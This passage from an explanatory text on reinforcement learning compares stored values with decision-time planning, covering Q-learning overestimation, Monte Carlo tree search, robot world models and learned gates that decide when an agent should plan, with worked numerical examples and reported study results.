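The first drawback of learning long-run value in advance is that it takes a lot of experience. Guez and colleagues' agent needed 20 million steps to solve 80% of Sokoban levels and a billion to solve 99%. A robot that acts ten times a second would take 23 days to complete 20 million steps and more than three years to complete a billion.

Even the snack problem can take a long time to learn if the agent has to find the working route itself. Suppose it has learned that the snack is worth 1 and that going back from B leads to the snack. It takes the action that looks best 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. It works in S only 5% of the time and continues from B 5% of the time, so it reaches C about once in 380 episodes. It has to reach C twice before continuing looks better than going back. The score stays flat for a long time and then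 rises suddenly.

The second drawback is that errors can compound, because each estimate is used to update others. Suppose two actions are both worth 5, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The higher estimate will be 5.5 on average, and Q-learning passes this overestimate of 0.5 back to earlier states.

With a table, further experience usually corrects such errors. But a neural network uses the same parameters for many states, so raising one estimate can raise its own target. For example, suppose a network has a single parameter w and values one state at w and the next at 2w. No reward ever follows, so both states are really worth 0. If w is 1, the target for the first state is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and with a learning rate of 0.5, w rises to 1.4. Each further update to the first state raises w by another 40%. Updates to the second state would lower w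 again, so the estimates grow without limit only if the agent updates the first state much more often.

Predicted values can climb far above the returns the agent actually collects. The problem is worse when the agent learns only from recorded data, because it can't try an overrated action and discover the error. Common remedies are to train two networks and use the lower estimate, or to compute targets from an older copy of the network that changes slowly. Ruoss and colleagues' transformer avoided the problem because its targets came from Stockfish rather than its own estimates.

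The third drawback is that a stored value doesn't record why an action is good. If the reward for finishing changes, the agent can't identify which of its other values are out of date, so stored values adapt slowly.

The chess transformer treats every forced win as a 100% chance of winning, so it rates a checkmate in three moves no higher than one in five. It also has no memory of the plan it was following and may switch between winning plans from move to move. Ruoss and colleagues found that it sometimes drew or lost games it should have won, so they added the Stockfish check.

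Finding out why a network made a mistake can take a research project. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied a position in which a Leela network, playing without search, could give checkmate in one move. The network gave that move a probability of 28.8% but gave a different move 35.8%. By changing parts of the network's internal activity, they traced the error to the excessive weight it gave to defences involving one pawn. A program that simulated each legal move one step ahead would have found the checkmate.

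## Planning before each action

The Leela network in the last section missed a checkmate that one step of simulation would have revealed. An agent that plans at decision time can catch such mistakes, and it can respond to a new goal without relearning any values.

### Trying every sequence

The simplest planner simulates every sequence of actions up to a fixed depth and takes the first action of the best one. With three actions and a depth of ten, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences. Even if sequences that begin alike share their early steps, the planner simulates 88,572 steps, which takes about a minute and a half at a millisecond each. Each extra step of depth triples the number of sequences, so a depth of 20 means about 3.5 billion. If each action can also have two possible results, ten steps can unfold in about 60 million ways.

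A planner can stop much earlier if it adds a stored value for the state where each simulation ends:

score = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿV(sₙ)

Here r₁ to rₙ are the simulated rewards, and V(sₙ) is the stored value of the last simulated state. In the snack problem, if the stored value of B is 9, simulating one step is enough to show that working scores higher than the snack, at 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 against 1.

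The agent can choose correctly even when its stored value for B is quite wrong. Any V(B) above 1.11 makes it work, and if the estimate is lower, simulating a second step may still lead it to work. Suppose the agent values B at 0.5 and C at 8. After one simulated step, working scores only 0.45, so the agent takes the snack. After two steps, working and continuing scores 0.81 × 8 = 6.48, so the agent works. The deeper search doesn't use the bad estimate for B. It also discounts any remaining error, so at γ = 0.9 an error in a value ten steps ahead counts for about a third of its size. Both benefits depend on an accurate world model.

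### Sampling and replanning

A robot arm can move any distance in any direction, so a planner can't list all its actions. Engineers usually control such machines with model-predictive control, which repeats four steps:

1. Propose many sequences of actions.
2. Simulate each sequence in the world model and score it.
3. Carry out only the first action of the best sequence.
4. Observe the result and plan again from there.

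Replanning corrects for surprises. If a block slips in the gripper, the next plan starts from where the block really is.

Purely random proposals waste most of the simulations. Many planners therefore use the cross-entropy method, which narrows the proposals over several rounds. Suppose a robot has to push a block 4 cm, and the first five proposals are −2, 0, 1, 3 and 6 cm. The best two are 3 and 6, which miss by 1 and 2 cm. The planner draws its next proposals from a bell curve with their average, 4.5, and their spread, 1.5. After a few rounds, the proposals cluster near 4. For plans with several steps, the planner keeps a separate curve for each step.

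The planner can also start from its previous plan, shifted by the step it just carried out, so it needs fewer rounds. The robot planner in *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) does this and also limits each movement of a real arm to 5 cm, however far the proposals spread.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Board games have a fixed list of moves but far too many sequences of moves to check them all. Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of simulated futures one branch at a time, concentrating on the promising ones. Modern versions use a neural network that estimates a value for each state and a probability for each action in that state (the prior).

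Each simulation has four stages:

- **Selection.** Starting from the current state, the search repeatedly follows the action with the highest score until it reaches a state outside the tree.
- **Expansion.** It adds that state to the tree.
- **Evaluation.** The network estimates the new state's value. If the episode has ended, the value is 0 and only the rewards count.
- **Backup.** The search passes the result back along the path, discounting it and adding rewards, and updates the average result of each action it took.

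The selection score comes from the PUCT formula:

score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average result of action a so far, or 0 if the search hasn't tried it. P(s, a) is the prior, N(s) is the number of visits to the state, and N(s, a) is the number of times the search took action a in that state. The constant c sets how much the search explores. An action scores well if its results have been good, or if the network gives it a high prior and the search has rarely tried it.

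We can apply this to the snack problem with all rewards divided by 10, so that the snack gives 0.1 and finishing gives 1. We set γ to 0.9 and c to 1. Suppose the network is poor and assigns probabilities of 0.6 to the snack and 0.4 to working in S. In B, it assigns 0.7 to continuing and 0.3 to going back. Its value estimates are 0.5 for B and 0.8 for C, while the true values are 0.9 and 1.

| Simulation | Score of the snack | Score of working | Path | Result passed back to S |
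|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | Snack | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.57 | Work | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.80 | Work, continue | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.82 | Work, continue, finish | 0.81 |

In the first simulation, S has one visit (from its own evaluation), so the scores equal the priors and the search tries the snack, which has the higher prior. In the second, the snack scores 0.1 + 0.6 × 1.41/2 = 0.52 and working, still untried, scores 0.4 × 1.41 = 0.57. The search therefore tries working, adds B and passes back 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The third simulation reaches C and passes back 0.81 × 0.8 = 0.65, and the fourth collects the actual reward.

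Working has three visits and an average of 0.64, while the snack has one visit and an average of 0.1. The agent takes the most visited action, so it chooses to work, although the network alone would have favoured the snack. In a two-player game, the result also changes sign at each level, because a position that is good for one player is bad for the other.

The search needs a world model to determine what follows each action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* contrasts AlphaZero, which searched with the exact rules of its games, with its successor MuZero, which learned a model from experience. MuZero's model turns observations into an internal state and learns to predict only rewards, values and the policy, because the search uses nothing else. It doesn't predict what the board or screen will look like.

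### Planning between actions

The classic method of background planning, Dyna, applies ordinary learning rules to simulated experience. In the Q-learning example, the agent needed three passes along the working route before its estimate for working rose above the snack's value. With a world model, it could make one real pass and two simulated ones and end up with the same estimates. It would still have to actually reach C once.

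*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, published in *Nature* in 2025 by Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, describes DreamerV3, an agent that learns to choose actions almost entirely from imagined experience. Its world model compresses camera images or other observations into an internal state and predicts how that state will change. Starting from remembered situations, the agent imagines runs of about 15 steps. An actor and a critic learn from these runs, and the critic estimates the rewards beyond the last step. In the real environment, the agent chooses actions using only the actor, without looking ahead.

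DreamerV3 is a model-based agent with a reactive policy. It learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings. It was also the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human recordings or a designed sequence of easier tasks.

Decision-time planning and background planning have different weaknesses. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) observe in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* that decision-time planners often adapt quickly to new situations but may struggle with long-term reasoning, for example when rewards are sparse. Background planning needs less real experience than model-free learning, but the resulting policy can fail just as badly as a model-free one in situations unlike those it learned from.

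MuZero combines both by searching before each action and then training its network to predict how often the search visited each action. In the worked example, training would move the network's probability for working from 0.4 towards 0.75. The improved network then guides the next search.

### What search adds

AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 Go program that preceded AlphaZero, played far better with search than without it. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reports a rating of 5,185 Elo for the full system with five seconds per move. The same network without search, playing the move it considered most likely, reached 3,055, slightly below AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion in 2015. The gap is 2,130 points, and a lead of only 200 means winning about three games in four.

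The comparison understates how much search contributed to the program's play, because the network had been trained to imitate the program's own search. Hamrick and colleagues separated the effects of search during training and during play in MuZero. They tested it on two Atari games, a simplified Pac-Man called Minipacman, Sokoban, Go on a small 9×9 board, and three simulated control tasks. The scores below are medians, scaled so that an untrained network scores 0% and full MuZero scores 100%.

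| Version | Deep search sets the learning targets | Search picks actions during training | Search picks actions in the test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | No | No | No | 46.7% |
| Learn | Yes | No | No | 68.5% |
| Data | No | Yes | No | 66.7% |
| Learn and data | Yes | Yes | No | 90.3% |
| Full MuZero | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% |

Search helped most during training. It produced better targets for the policy, and it found better actions, which led the agent to more useful situations to learn from. An agent trained with search in both roles kept about 90% of the full score when tested without search. Search at test time gave a large benefit only in Go and in Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum.

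The search trees didn't have to be deep. When Hamrick and colleagues limited the search to two steps during training, the agents still learned reasonable policies in Sokoban and Go, the tasks that seem to need the most foresight. Unlimited depth helped in Sokoban, Go, Ms. Pac-Man and Acrobot but hurt in Minipacman. In every task except Go, it was also enough to balance exploration against known results only at the first step and sample later actions from the policy.

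Searching more at test time than in training did little to improve scores. In the seven tasks other than Go, full MuZero scored 7.4 percentage points higher than the same agent without search. It trained with 10 to 50 simulations per action in these tasks, and raising the number to 625 at test time lowered its score by a median of 4.7 points. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced the learned model with the exact simulator, extra simulations raised the score by only about 2 points. The score in Ms. Pac-Man more than doubled, but the simulator also gave the agent information it normally lacked about when the ghosts would stop being edible.

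Search didn't make up for unfamiliar situations either. Agents trained on a few Minipacman mazes did slightly better on new ones as the number of simulations increased to 125, but sharply worse beyond that. When they planned with the exact simulator, they improved more but levelled off well below agents trained directly on such mazes.

These tasks were mostly predictable, with little hidden from the agent, and each agent learned only one of them. The results suggest that a designer should compare an agent with and without search at test time before deciding to run search for every action. Board games, including chess in the previous section's comparison, are where search has clearly been worth the extra computation.

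### Robots that plan in learned models

A robot needs a learned world model because nobody can write rules for how every object will slide, tip or bend. The planner in *V-JEPA 2*, described in the section on internal signals, chose its actions with the cross-entropy method. Assran and colleagues compared it with Octo, a reactive policy that imitates recorded demonstrations. Both reached a target position every time, but the planner did better with a cup. It grasped the cup in 65% of attempts, compared with 15% for Octo, and picked it up and put it in place in 80%, compared with 15%. These percentages are averages across two laboratories, with ten attempts at each task in each laboratory.

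Predicting summaries instead of full images made planning much faster. Assran and colleagues also planned with Cosmos, a model that generates video, on the same graphics processor. Choosing an action with Cosmos took 4 minutes for 800 simulations, or 0.3 seconds each. The V-JEPA 2 planner ran 8,000 simulations in 16 seconds, or 0.002 seconds each. At the speed of Cosmos, picking up and placing an object would take over an hour.

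Even 16 seconds of planning is too long for anything that moves, since the delay is itself a disadvantage. Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) found in *Finding the Time to Think* that running more simulations in an AlphaZero-style search improved the actions but increased the delay. The network alone responded in about 2 milliseconds.

The V-JEPA 2 planner planned only one step ahead. That was enough because it had the intermediate photographs, and moving closer to the next one was always right. Zholus and colleagues, also at Meta, gave their planner only a photograph of the final result. They trained larger world models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on 6,692 hours of recorded robot actions from 12 kinds of robot. Planning several steps ahead with the largest model took several seconds on multiple graphics processors.

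The table compares their two largest models with two reactive policies that follow written instructions.

| System | How it chooses | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | Plans | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | Plans | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| π₀-FAST | Reacts | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π₀.₅ | Reacts | 5% | 0% | 53% |

The planners did better on the simpler tasks and worse on the hardest one. Zholus and colleagues suspect that the reactive policies did poorly at lifting because words such as "lift" are rare in their training data. They caution against comparing the two approaches directly, since a photograph and a written instruction specify a task differently. The 27% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 80% either, because the planner that reached 80% had intermediate photographs.

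Tasks with an obstacle exposed a weakness in how such models learn. In simulation, the arm had to go around a kitchen appliance, which meant first moving away from the goal. Models trained to predict two steps from their own predictions did poorly, and a model with 300 million parameters beat one with a billion. After Zholus and colleagues added a final stage of training on ten-step predictions with sharper images, larger models did clearly better and learned to go around the appliance, though the smallest still got stuck on the wrong side.

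Planners can also save time by starting from better proposals. Zholus and colleagues' planner had no learned policy to suggest actions, but *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy and a world model together. The policy proposes several plans, and the planner adjusts each one by calculating how small changes to its actions would alter the predicted distance to the goal. In ten simulated tasks, LeWAM succeeded 93.5% of the time, compared with 50.9% for a similar world model that used the cross-entropy method. On four visual tasks, it made 52.5 plans per second, compared with 1.62. For goals 100 steps away, its success rate was 46.2%, compared with 10.9%.

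How a model represents a scene also matters. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) describes a world model organised around objects instead of image patches. In a set of robot-arm tasks, the model reached an overall success rate of 86.1%, compared with 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1, the successor of V-JEPA 2. With a better predictor but still using patches, V-JEPA 2.1 reached 58.3%.

Distant goals remain hard for all of these systems to reach. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) reports tests on AntMaze, in which a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze. Planners that chose individual joint movements could reach goals one cell away, but at two cells they succeeded at most 1% of the time. Planners that used learned skills, each covering a short run of movements, reached some goals at every distance tested, but their success rate fell from 71–90% at one cell to 3–11% at four.

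### How planning goes wrong

Long plans are difficult partly because small errors compound. If each predicted step has a 95% chance of being right, and one wrong step spoils the plan, a ten-step plan has about a 60% chance of being right (0.95¹⁰) and a 20-step plan about 36%. At 99% per step, a ten-step plan still has about a 90% chance. This calculation is simplified, since real errors are usually partial and some cancel out. But accuracy per step can also fall as the plan goes on, because after the first step a learned model bases each prediction on its earlier ones, which may look unlike anything in its training data.

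A planner also tends to pick plans whose value its model overestimates, much as Q-learning favours overestimated actions, and the effect grows with the number of plans. Suppose 100 plans are all actually worth 5, and the model's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking plan will appear to be worth about 7.5. If the planner searches 10,000 such plans instead, the best-looking one will appear to be worth about 8.9, but the agent will still get 5.

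Model errors become dangerous when they are larger for bad plans than for good ones. For example, a delivery robot's model might come from recordings in a building with open doorways. In a new building, the model predicts that the robot can drive through a glass door as if it were an open doorway. If that route is the shortest, the planner will choose it, even if every other prediction is accurate. Replanning won't help, because the next plan will contain the same mistake.

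Hamrick and colleagues found this effect even with a perfect world model. They gave trained agents the exact simulator but replaced tree search with breadth-first search, which examines every action regardless of the probability the policy assigns to it. Performance collapsed, and in Sokoban it fell well below that of the policy alone. Because the simulator was exact, the errors had to come from the stored values. Hamrick and colleagues suggest these values are least reliable for actions the agent rarely takes, so a search that examines every action will often find one with a falsely high value.

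Some planners generate imagined states to aim for and then look for a way to reach them. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that most such agents accept these targets without checking them, including targets that no sequence of actions can reach. Adding a learned check of whether a target is reachable improved several kinds of planning agent.

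### Limiting the damage from model errors

The simplest remedy is to simulate fewer steps and use a stored value in place of the rest. DreamerV3 does this with its 15-step runs, and MuZero's good results with two-step trees suggest that short searches can be enough. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, started short simulated runs from remembered real states and found that longer runs could hurt learning. However, an agent that simulates fewer steps relies more on its stored values, which have errors of their own.

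Designers can also train the model the way the planner will use it. Ten-step training by Zholus and colleagues lowered prediction error over long runs and improved performance on the obstacle task, though sharper images may account for part of the gain. On the simpler tasks, prediction error on unseen recordings was a good guide to how well a planner would perform, and it is much easier to measure than success on a real robot.

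Neither remedy would warn the delivery robot about the glass door. To get such a warning, engineers often train several models on the same data, each with different random starting values or a different random sample of the data, and treat disagreement between the models as a sign of uncertainty. Suppose five models predict returns of 12, 3, 2, 11 and 2 for the route through the door, and 5, 5, 6, 4 and 5 for the corridor. The door has the higher average, 6 compared with 5. But if the planner subtracts the standard deviation from each average, the door scores 1.5 and the corridor 4.4, so the robot takes the corridor.

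There is some evidence for both parts of this method. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials*, Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) combined model-predictive control with an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions the planner averages. On a simulated running task, their agent matched one standard model-free algorithm with an eighth of the experience and another with a 125th. Much of that saving could come from having a world model at all, so the figures don't measure the benefit of the ensemble alone. In *MOPO*, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) trained agents on recorded data, subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from simulated rewards, and reported better results than earlier methods on standard tests.

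An uncertainty penalty works only if the models disagree where they are wrong. If all five learned from the same recordings of open doorways, they may all predict that the robot can drive through the glass. A large penalty keeps the agent away from unfamiliar situations. This is sensible for a robot at work, but it prevents the agent from gathering the data that would correct its models. During training, designers sometimes reward disagreement instead, so that the agent seeks out situations its models predict badly.

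Keeping the search close to actions the policy is already likely to choose also helps. MuZero's tree search does this through the prior, which probably explains why it held up so much better than breadth-first search. Fu and colleagues' planner starts from the policy's proposals and applies a small penalty for moving far from them. Staying close to the policy protects the agent from strange plans that look good only in the model, but it also makes the planner less likely to find a good plan that the policy would never have suggested.

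## Dividing time between reacting and planning

The V-JEPA 2 planner took about 16 seconds to plan each action, whether the next movement was difficult or obvious. An agent with both a reactive policy and a planner can plan only for the decisions that need it, but it has to recognise those decisions quickly, before doing any planning.

### What a computation is worth

The standard answer is the value of computation, which Muppidi and colleagues credit to Russell and Wefald (1991). It is the expected improvement in the decision minus the cost of the computing:

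value of computation = expected value of the choice after computing − expected value of the choice now − cost of the delay

Suppose the agent in the snack problem knows that the snack is worth 1 but isn't sure where working leads. It assigns a 10% chance that working is worth 8.1 and a 90% chance that it is worth nothing. Working then has an expected value of 0.81, so without planning the agent takes the snack. If planning would reveal what working is worth, the agent would work one time in ten and take the snack the other nine, for an average of 0.1 × 8.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.71, which is 0.71 more than it gets without planning. With γ = 0.9, each step of delay multiplies that 1.71 by 0.9, so planning is worthwhile if it takes five steps or fewer.

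Now suppose working could be worth at most 0.9. The agent is still unsure of the exact value, but planning can't change its choice, so it would only delay the snack.

In *Reflection and action under scarce resources*, Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989) also defined an expected value of computation. They suggested analysing past problem-solving offline so that the agent has less to work out when time is short.

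Such preparation matters because the agent can't apply the formula exactly without predicting what its planning would find, which also takes time. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2003) proved that choosing the best way to spend deliberation time is computationally hard in three settings that most real systems would have to handle. Designers therefore settle for an estimate that is quick to compute. Two studies from the summer of 2026 trained a gate, a small extra policy that decides when to plan.

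### Planning when the reactive policy is unsure

*When to Plan* (Labiosa and Hanna, 2026) measures both acting and planning in units of time. Each action takes one unit. Planning k steps ahead takes another αk units, and the agent then carries out all k actions without stopping to check. With α at 0.5, the paper's usual setting, a ten-step plan takes 5 units to compute and 10 to carry out, or 15 in total. Planning therefore saves time only if the reactive policy would need more than 15 steps to get equally far.

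The agent doesn't know in advance how long reacting would take. Suppose the reactive policy either reaches the goal in 10 steps or gets stuck and needs 60. If the chance of getting stuck is 10%, reacting takes 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 60 = 15 steps on average, the same as planning. Above 10%, planning is better. If α were 1, planning would take the equivalent of 20 steps, and the threshold would rise to 20%.

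To estimate this risk, Labiosa and Hanna made the reactive policy an ensemble of four networks. They trained the networks to imitate the planner on half of the tasks in each environment, leaving the other half unfamiliar. For continuous movements, the uncertainty score is the variance of the four proposed actions. For a choice between separate actions, such as left and right, the score measures how evenly the networks' average probabilities are spread across the actions. This second score is equally high whether two networks assign nearly all their probability to left and two to right, or all four assign similar probabilities to both.

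The gate receives this score, the distance to the goal and its previous choice, along with the same information from the three decisions before. It doesn't observe the environment directly, because an unfamiliar scene could mislead the gate just as it misleads the reactive policy. The gate then chooses either one reactive step or a short, medium or long plan. In three of the environments, these plans were 5, 10 and 15 steps long.

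The five environments were Box Push (a small version of Sokoban), DoorKey (find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal), Fetch (move a robot arm around obstacles), Maze, and Navigation in open space. The returns below are the negative of the total time spent planning and acting, averaged over 30 training runs with 300 test episodes each.

| Environment | Gate | Always react | Best fixed plan length | Gate's choices that were reactive |
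|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Push | −24.3 | −133.0 | −44.7 (medium) | 44% |
| DoorKey | −25.1 | −135.2 | −27.2 (medium) | 24% |
| Fetch | −12.2 | −132.4 | −30.0 (long) | 77% |
| Maze | −19.3 | −56.2 | −24.5 (long) | 51% |
| Navigation | −39.6 | −140.8 | −41.2 (short) | 20% |

The gate did better than every fixed strategy in all five environments. The gain was under 10% in DoorKey and Navigation, so a designer might reasonably prefer the simpler fixed plan there. However, the best fixed length varied between environments.

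The last column makes the agent look more reactive than it was. In Box Push, every choice that wasn't reactive was a long plan. A reactive choice covers one step and a long plan covers up to 15, so if the plans ran to the end, about 95% of the agent's moves came from the planner.

Labiosa and Hanna also removed the gate's inputs one at a time. Without the earlier readings, the average return fell from −24.1 to −43.5, and without the uncertainty score it fell to −36.8. The earlier readings probably help because they show whether the agent is getting closer to the goal. A reactive policy can be confident even when the agent is stuck behind an obstacle. The study didn't compare the gate with a simple rule, such as planning whenever the uncertainty score passes a threshold, so it's unclear how much the agent gained from a trained gate.

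The balance shifted when Labiosa and Hanna changed the conditions:

- **More noise.** With a little randomness in the agent's movements, the share of reactive choices rose from about 45% to 70%, and long plans fell from about 20% to 5%. The agent had to finish every plan it started, so errors built up along the way. An agent that could abandon a failing plan would probably lose less. With still more noise, short and medium plans became slightly more common again.
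- **Dearer planning.** As α rose, the gate planned less often, but the mix of short, medium and long plans stayed about the same. It had learned when to plan, but apparently not how far ahead.
- **A better reactive policy.** In Box Push, DoorKey and Maze, they let the networks go on learning from the planner's moves. The gate called the planner where the networks were unsure, which produced training data for exactly those situations, and the uncertainty fell. By the end of training the agent only reacted.

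The planner had a perfect world model throughout, so only the reactive policy could be wrong in an unfamiliar situation, and unfamiliarity was a clear reason to plan. With a learned model, the planner may be wrong in the same situations as the policy. The delivery robot's reactive policy might well be unsure about a glass door, but switching to the planner wouldn't help if its model predicts an open doorway.

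### When the world doesn't wait

Those environments did not change while the agent was planning. In real-time reinforcement learning, the environment keeps changing, so a good action can come too late. Muppidi and colleagues built versions of Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake that advance at a fixed rate whether or not the agent has finished planning.

Their gate chooses a planning budget of one to four frames, where a frame is one step of the game. With a budget of four, a tree search runs for four frames. Meanwhile, a reflex policy, which is the search's network used without search, picks the moves for the first three frames, and the search picks the move for the fourth. The search starts by simulating those three reflex moves, so it plans from the position where its move will take effect. Otherwise it might plan a turn at a junction that Pac-Man had already passed.

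Every budget allows 32 simulations per frame, or 128 over four frames. The amount of computing is therefore fixed, and the gate controls only whether the agent uses it for several quick searches or one deep one. The agent searches even with the shortest budget, so "reacting" here means searching briefly.

Muppidi and colleagues trained the gate on top of a finished planner, which they kept fixed. The gate's inputs are the game screen, the planner's internal features and its estimate of the current value. Running the gate takes far less time than a search, so deciding how long to think adds almost no time. The scores are averages over 100 episodes.

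| Game | Best fixed budget | Gate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 2,149 (three frames) | 2,370 | 10% |
| Tetris | 27.6 (three frames) | 45.6 | 65% |
| Snake | 14.91 (one frame) | 16.54 | 11% |

They also tested Hex and Go with a clock, where the board doesn't change while a player thinks, but each player has a limited total time. An average score of 0.5 means two players are evenly matched. The gate scored 0.58 in Hex, compared with 0.46 for the best alternative, and 0.59 in Go, compared with 0.51. With little time, the gate mostly chose the shortest searches, and with more time it chose deep ones much more often.

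The agent tended to search longer when it was in danger in Tetris and Snake, but did the opposite in Pac-Man. In Tetris, it used one-frame searches almost only when the board was nearly empty, and searched for two or four frames when the board was at least a quarter full. In Snake, longer searches became more common when the snake had few safe moves. In Pac-Man, the agent searched for one frame when a ghost was close and four when the nearest ghost was far away.

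The value of computation explains the difference. Danger makes a good decision more valuable, but it can also make delay more harmful. Suppose that near a ghost, a reflex move has a 5% chance of being fatal, a move from a one-frame search 2%, and a move from a four-frame search 1%. If the agent spends four frames on one deep search, it makes three reflex moves and then the searched move, so Pac-Man survives with probability 0.95³ × 0.99 ≈ 0.85. With four one-frame searches, the probability is 0.98⁴ ≈ 0.92. When the ghost is far away, reflex moves are safe, so the deep search adds little risk. A crowded Tetris board is also dangerous, but a few frames of delay are seldom fatal there, while a badly placed piece does lasting damage.

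To check that the results weren't an artefact of simulated delays, Muppidi and colleagues ran the games on one graphics processor and the search on another, with no retraining. They tried three types of processor and five game speeds, from 8 to 12 frames per second. At 9 frames per second, a four-frame budget allows 444 milliseconds. On the fastest processor, an H100, searches took 122 milliseconds on average, and 95% finished within 205 milliseconds. Scores at this speed stayed close to those in simulation in all three games.

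The arrangement became unreliable when time was short. In Tetris at 12 frames per second, the slowest processor missed 51% of its deadlines, compared with 0.014% for the H100. In Pac-Man at the same speed, the middle processor missed 30%, even though at least 95% of searches finished within the time allowed for a four-frame plan. Many of the misses may have occurred under shorter time budgets.

This search also relied on a perfect simulator, which it needed to predict where the reflex moves would leave the agent. The choice of planner substantially affected the results, and Muppidi and colleagues set the available budgets by hand. Faster computing may also help more than a gate. In the tests they used to choose a planner, one that could run 128 simulations in a single frame scored 3,235 in Pac-Man, compared with the gate's 2,370, though the two sets of tests may not be directly comparable.

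### Robots that run at two speeds

Some robot systems avoid choosing between reacting and planning by running both kinds of control all the time. Labiosa and Hanna give the example of Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, in which a small, fast model runs on the robot and a larger, slower one runs in the cloud. The slow model interprets the scene and the instructions, and the fast one turns the slow model's latest guidance into movements.

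The main difficulty with this design is that the guidance is always somewhat out of date. Suppose the fast controller sends 50 commands a second and the slow model takes half a second to process each image before it starts on the next. Each piece of guidance then lasts for 25 commands. The image it is based on is half a second old when the guidance arrives and a full second old when the next guidance replaces it. If someone is sliding a cup along the table at 20 centimetres a second, the cup has moved 20 centimetres by then. The robot will miss the cup if the guidance was "move to this point", but "grasp the red cup" still works, provided that the fast controller can locate the cup itself.

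Raising the fast controller's rate to 200 commands a second wouldn't fix this, because the robot would follow the same outdated guidance more smoothly. The designer also has to decide what the fast controller does when guidance stops arriving, such as when the network connection drops. A robot arm might stop and hold its position, but a walking robot has to keep its balance.

Running both models continuously removes the risk of a gate skipping planning when it is needed, but the slow model then uses as much computing on easy moments as on hard ones.

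### When planning pays for people

Psychologists have studied the same trade-off with the two-step task, an experiment that Daw and colleagues designed. In one version, a person picks one of two spaceships. Each ship flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30% of the time. On the planet, the person picks one of two aliens, each with a slowly changing chance of giving treasure.

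A person's next choice is informative when a ship flies to its less usual planet and the person finds treasure there. Someone who relies on stored values tends to pick the same ship again because it led to a reward, while someone who plans tends to switch because the other ship reaches that planet more often. Most people's choices show a mixture of the two strategies.

*When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2016) simulated the task and found that planning brought almost no extra reward. One reason is that the ships are unreliable. If the best alien on one planet gives treasure 60% of the time and the best on the other gives it 50% of the time, the right ship leads to a 57% chance of treasure and the wrong one to a 53% chance. With reliable ships, the gap would be 10 percentage points instead of 4.

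They identified five changes that make planning pay:

- larger differences between good and bad options
- payoffs that change faster, though not so fast that nobody can learn them
- actions that reliably lead where they should
- only one option on each planet, so that a good choice there can't make up for a bad choice of ship
- payoffs in points, which reveal more than a win or a loss does

Each change did little by itself. All five together made the link between planning and reward about 230 times stronger.

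Kool and colleagues then gave 406 people either the original task or the new one. The researchers estimated how much each person planned on a scale from 0 (stored values only) to 1 (planning only). The median was 0.27 in the original task and 0.48 in the new one. In the new task, people who planned more also earned more, with a correlation of 0.55. In the original task, the correlation was 0.10, which could be due to chance. The researchers acknowledge that people may have planned more because of some other feature of the new task, such as its reliable ships or its negative payoffs, rather than because they had weighed the benefit of planning.

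A 2017 follow-up, *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems*, tested this by raising the stakes on some trials. Where planning earned more reward, people planned more when the stakes were high, with the median rising from 0.65 to 0.87, according to the paper's supplement. In the original task, higher stakes did not significantly change how much people planned, although they did make people choose the best-looking options more consistently. This is better evidence that people respond to the value of planning, since each person faced both levels of stakes in the same task.

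The same five conditions are worth checking before adding a planner to an artificial agent. Even a perfect planner may help little if the agent's options are all about equally good or its actions often have unintended results.

### Setting a planning budget

1. Time the planner on the hardware it will run on, at several budgets. Record the slowest 1% of cases as well as the average, and convert the times into steps of the environment.
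2. Score the agent at each fixed budget, including no planning, while the environment keeps moving. The best of these is the score a gate has to beat.
3. Find out how much a gate could gain. Start the agent from the same set of situations with each budget and note which works best in each. Suppose that in half of the situations reacting scores 10 and planning 8, while in the other half reacting scores 2 and planning 7. Always planning averages 7.5 and a perfect gate 8.5, so the most a gate could add is 1 point. Repeat each run several times, because picking the best of a few noisy scores exaggerates the gain.
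4. If the possible gain is large enough, try a simple rule first. For example, let the agent plan only when its networks disagree by more than a set amount and it has time to finish. Train a gate only if it clearly beats this rule on new situations.
5. Decide what the agent does while it plans and what it does if the plan is late. Have the planner start from the state the agent will be in when the plan is ready.
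6. Once the agent is running, make it plan on a small random share of the occasions when it would normally react, wherever a delay is safe. If the plans often lead to better results, the rule is missing cases in which the reactive policy is confident and wrong.
7. Repeat the measurements whenever the reactive policy, the world model or the hardware changes. A reactive policy that has improved may no longer need the planner, and a faster processor may make deep planning affordable at every step.

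## Choosing actions in language-model agents

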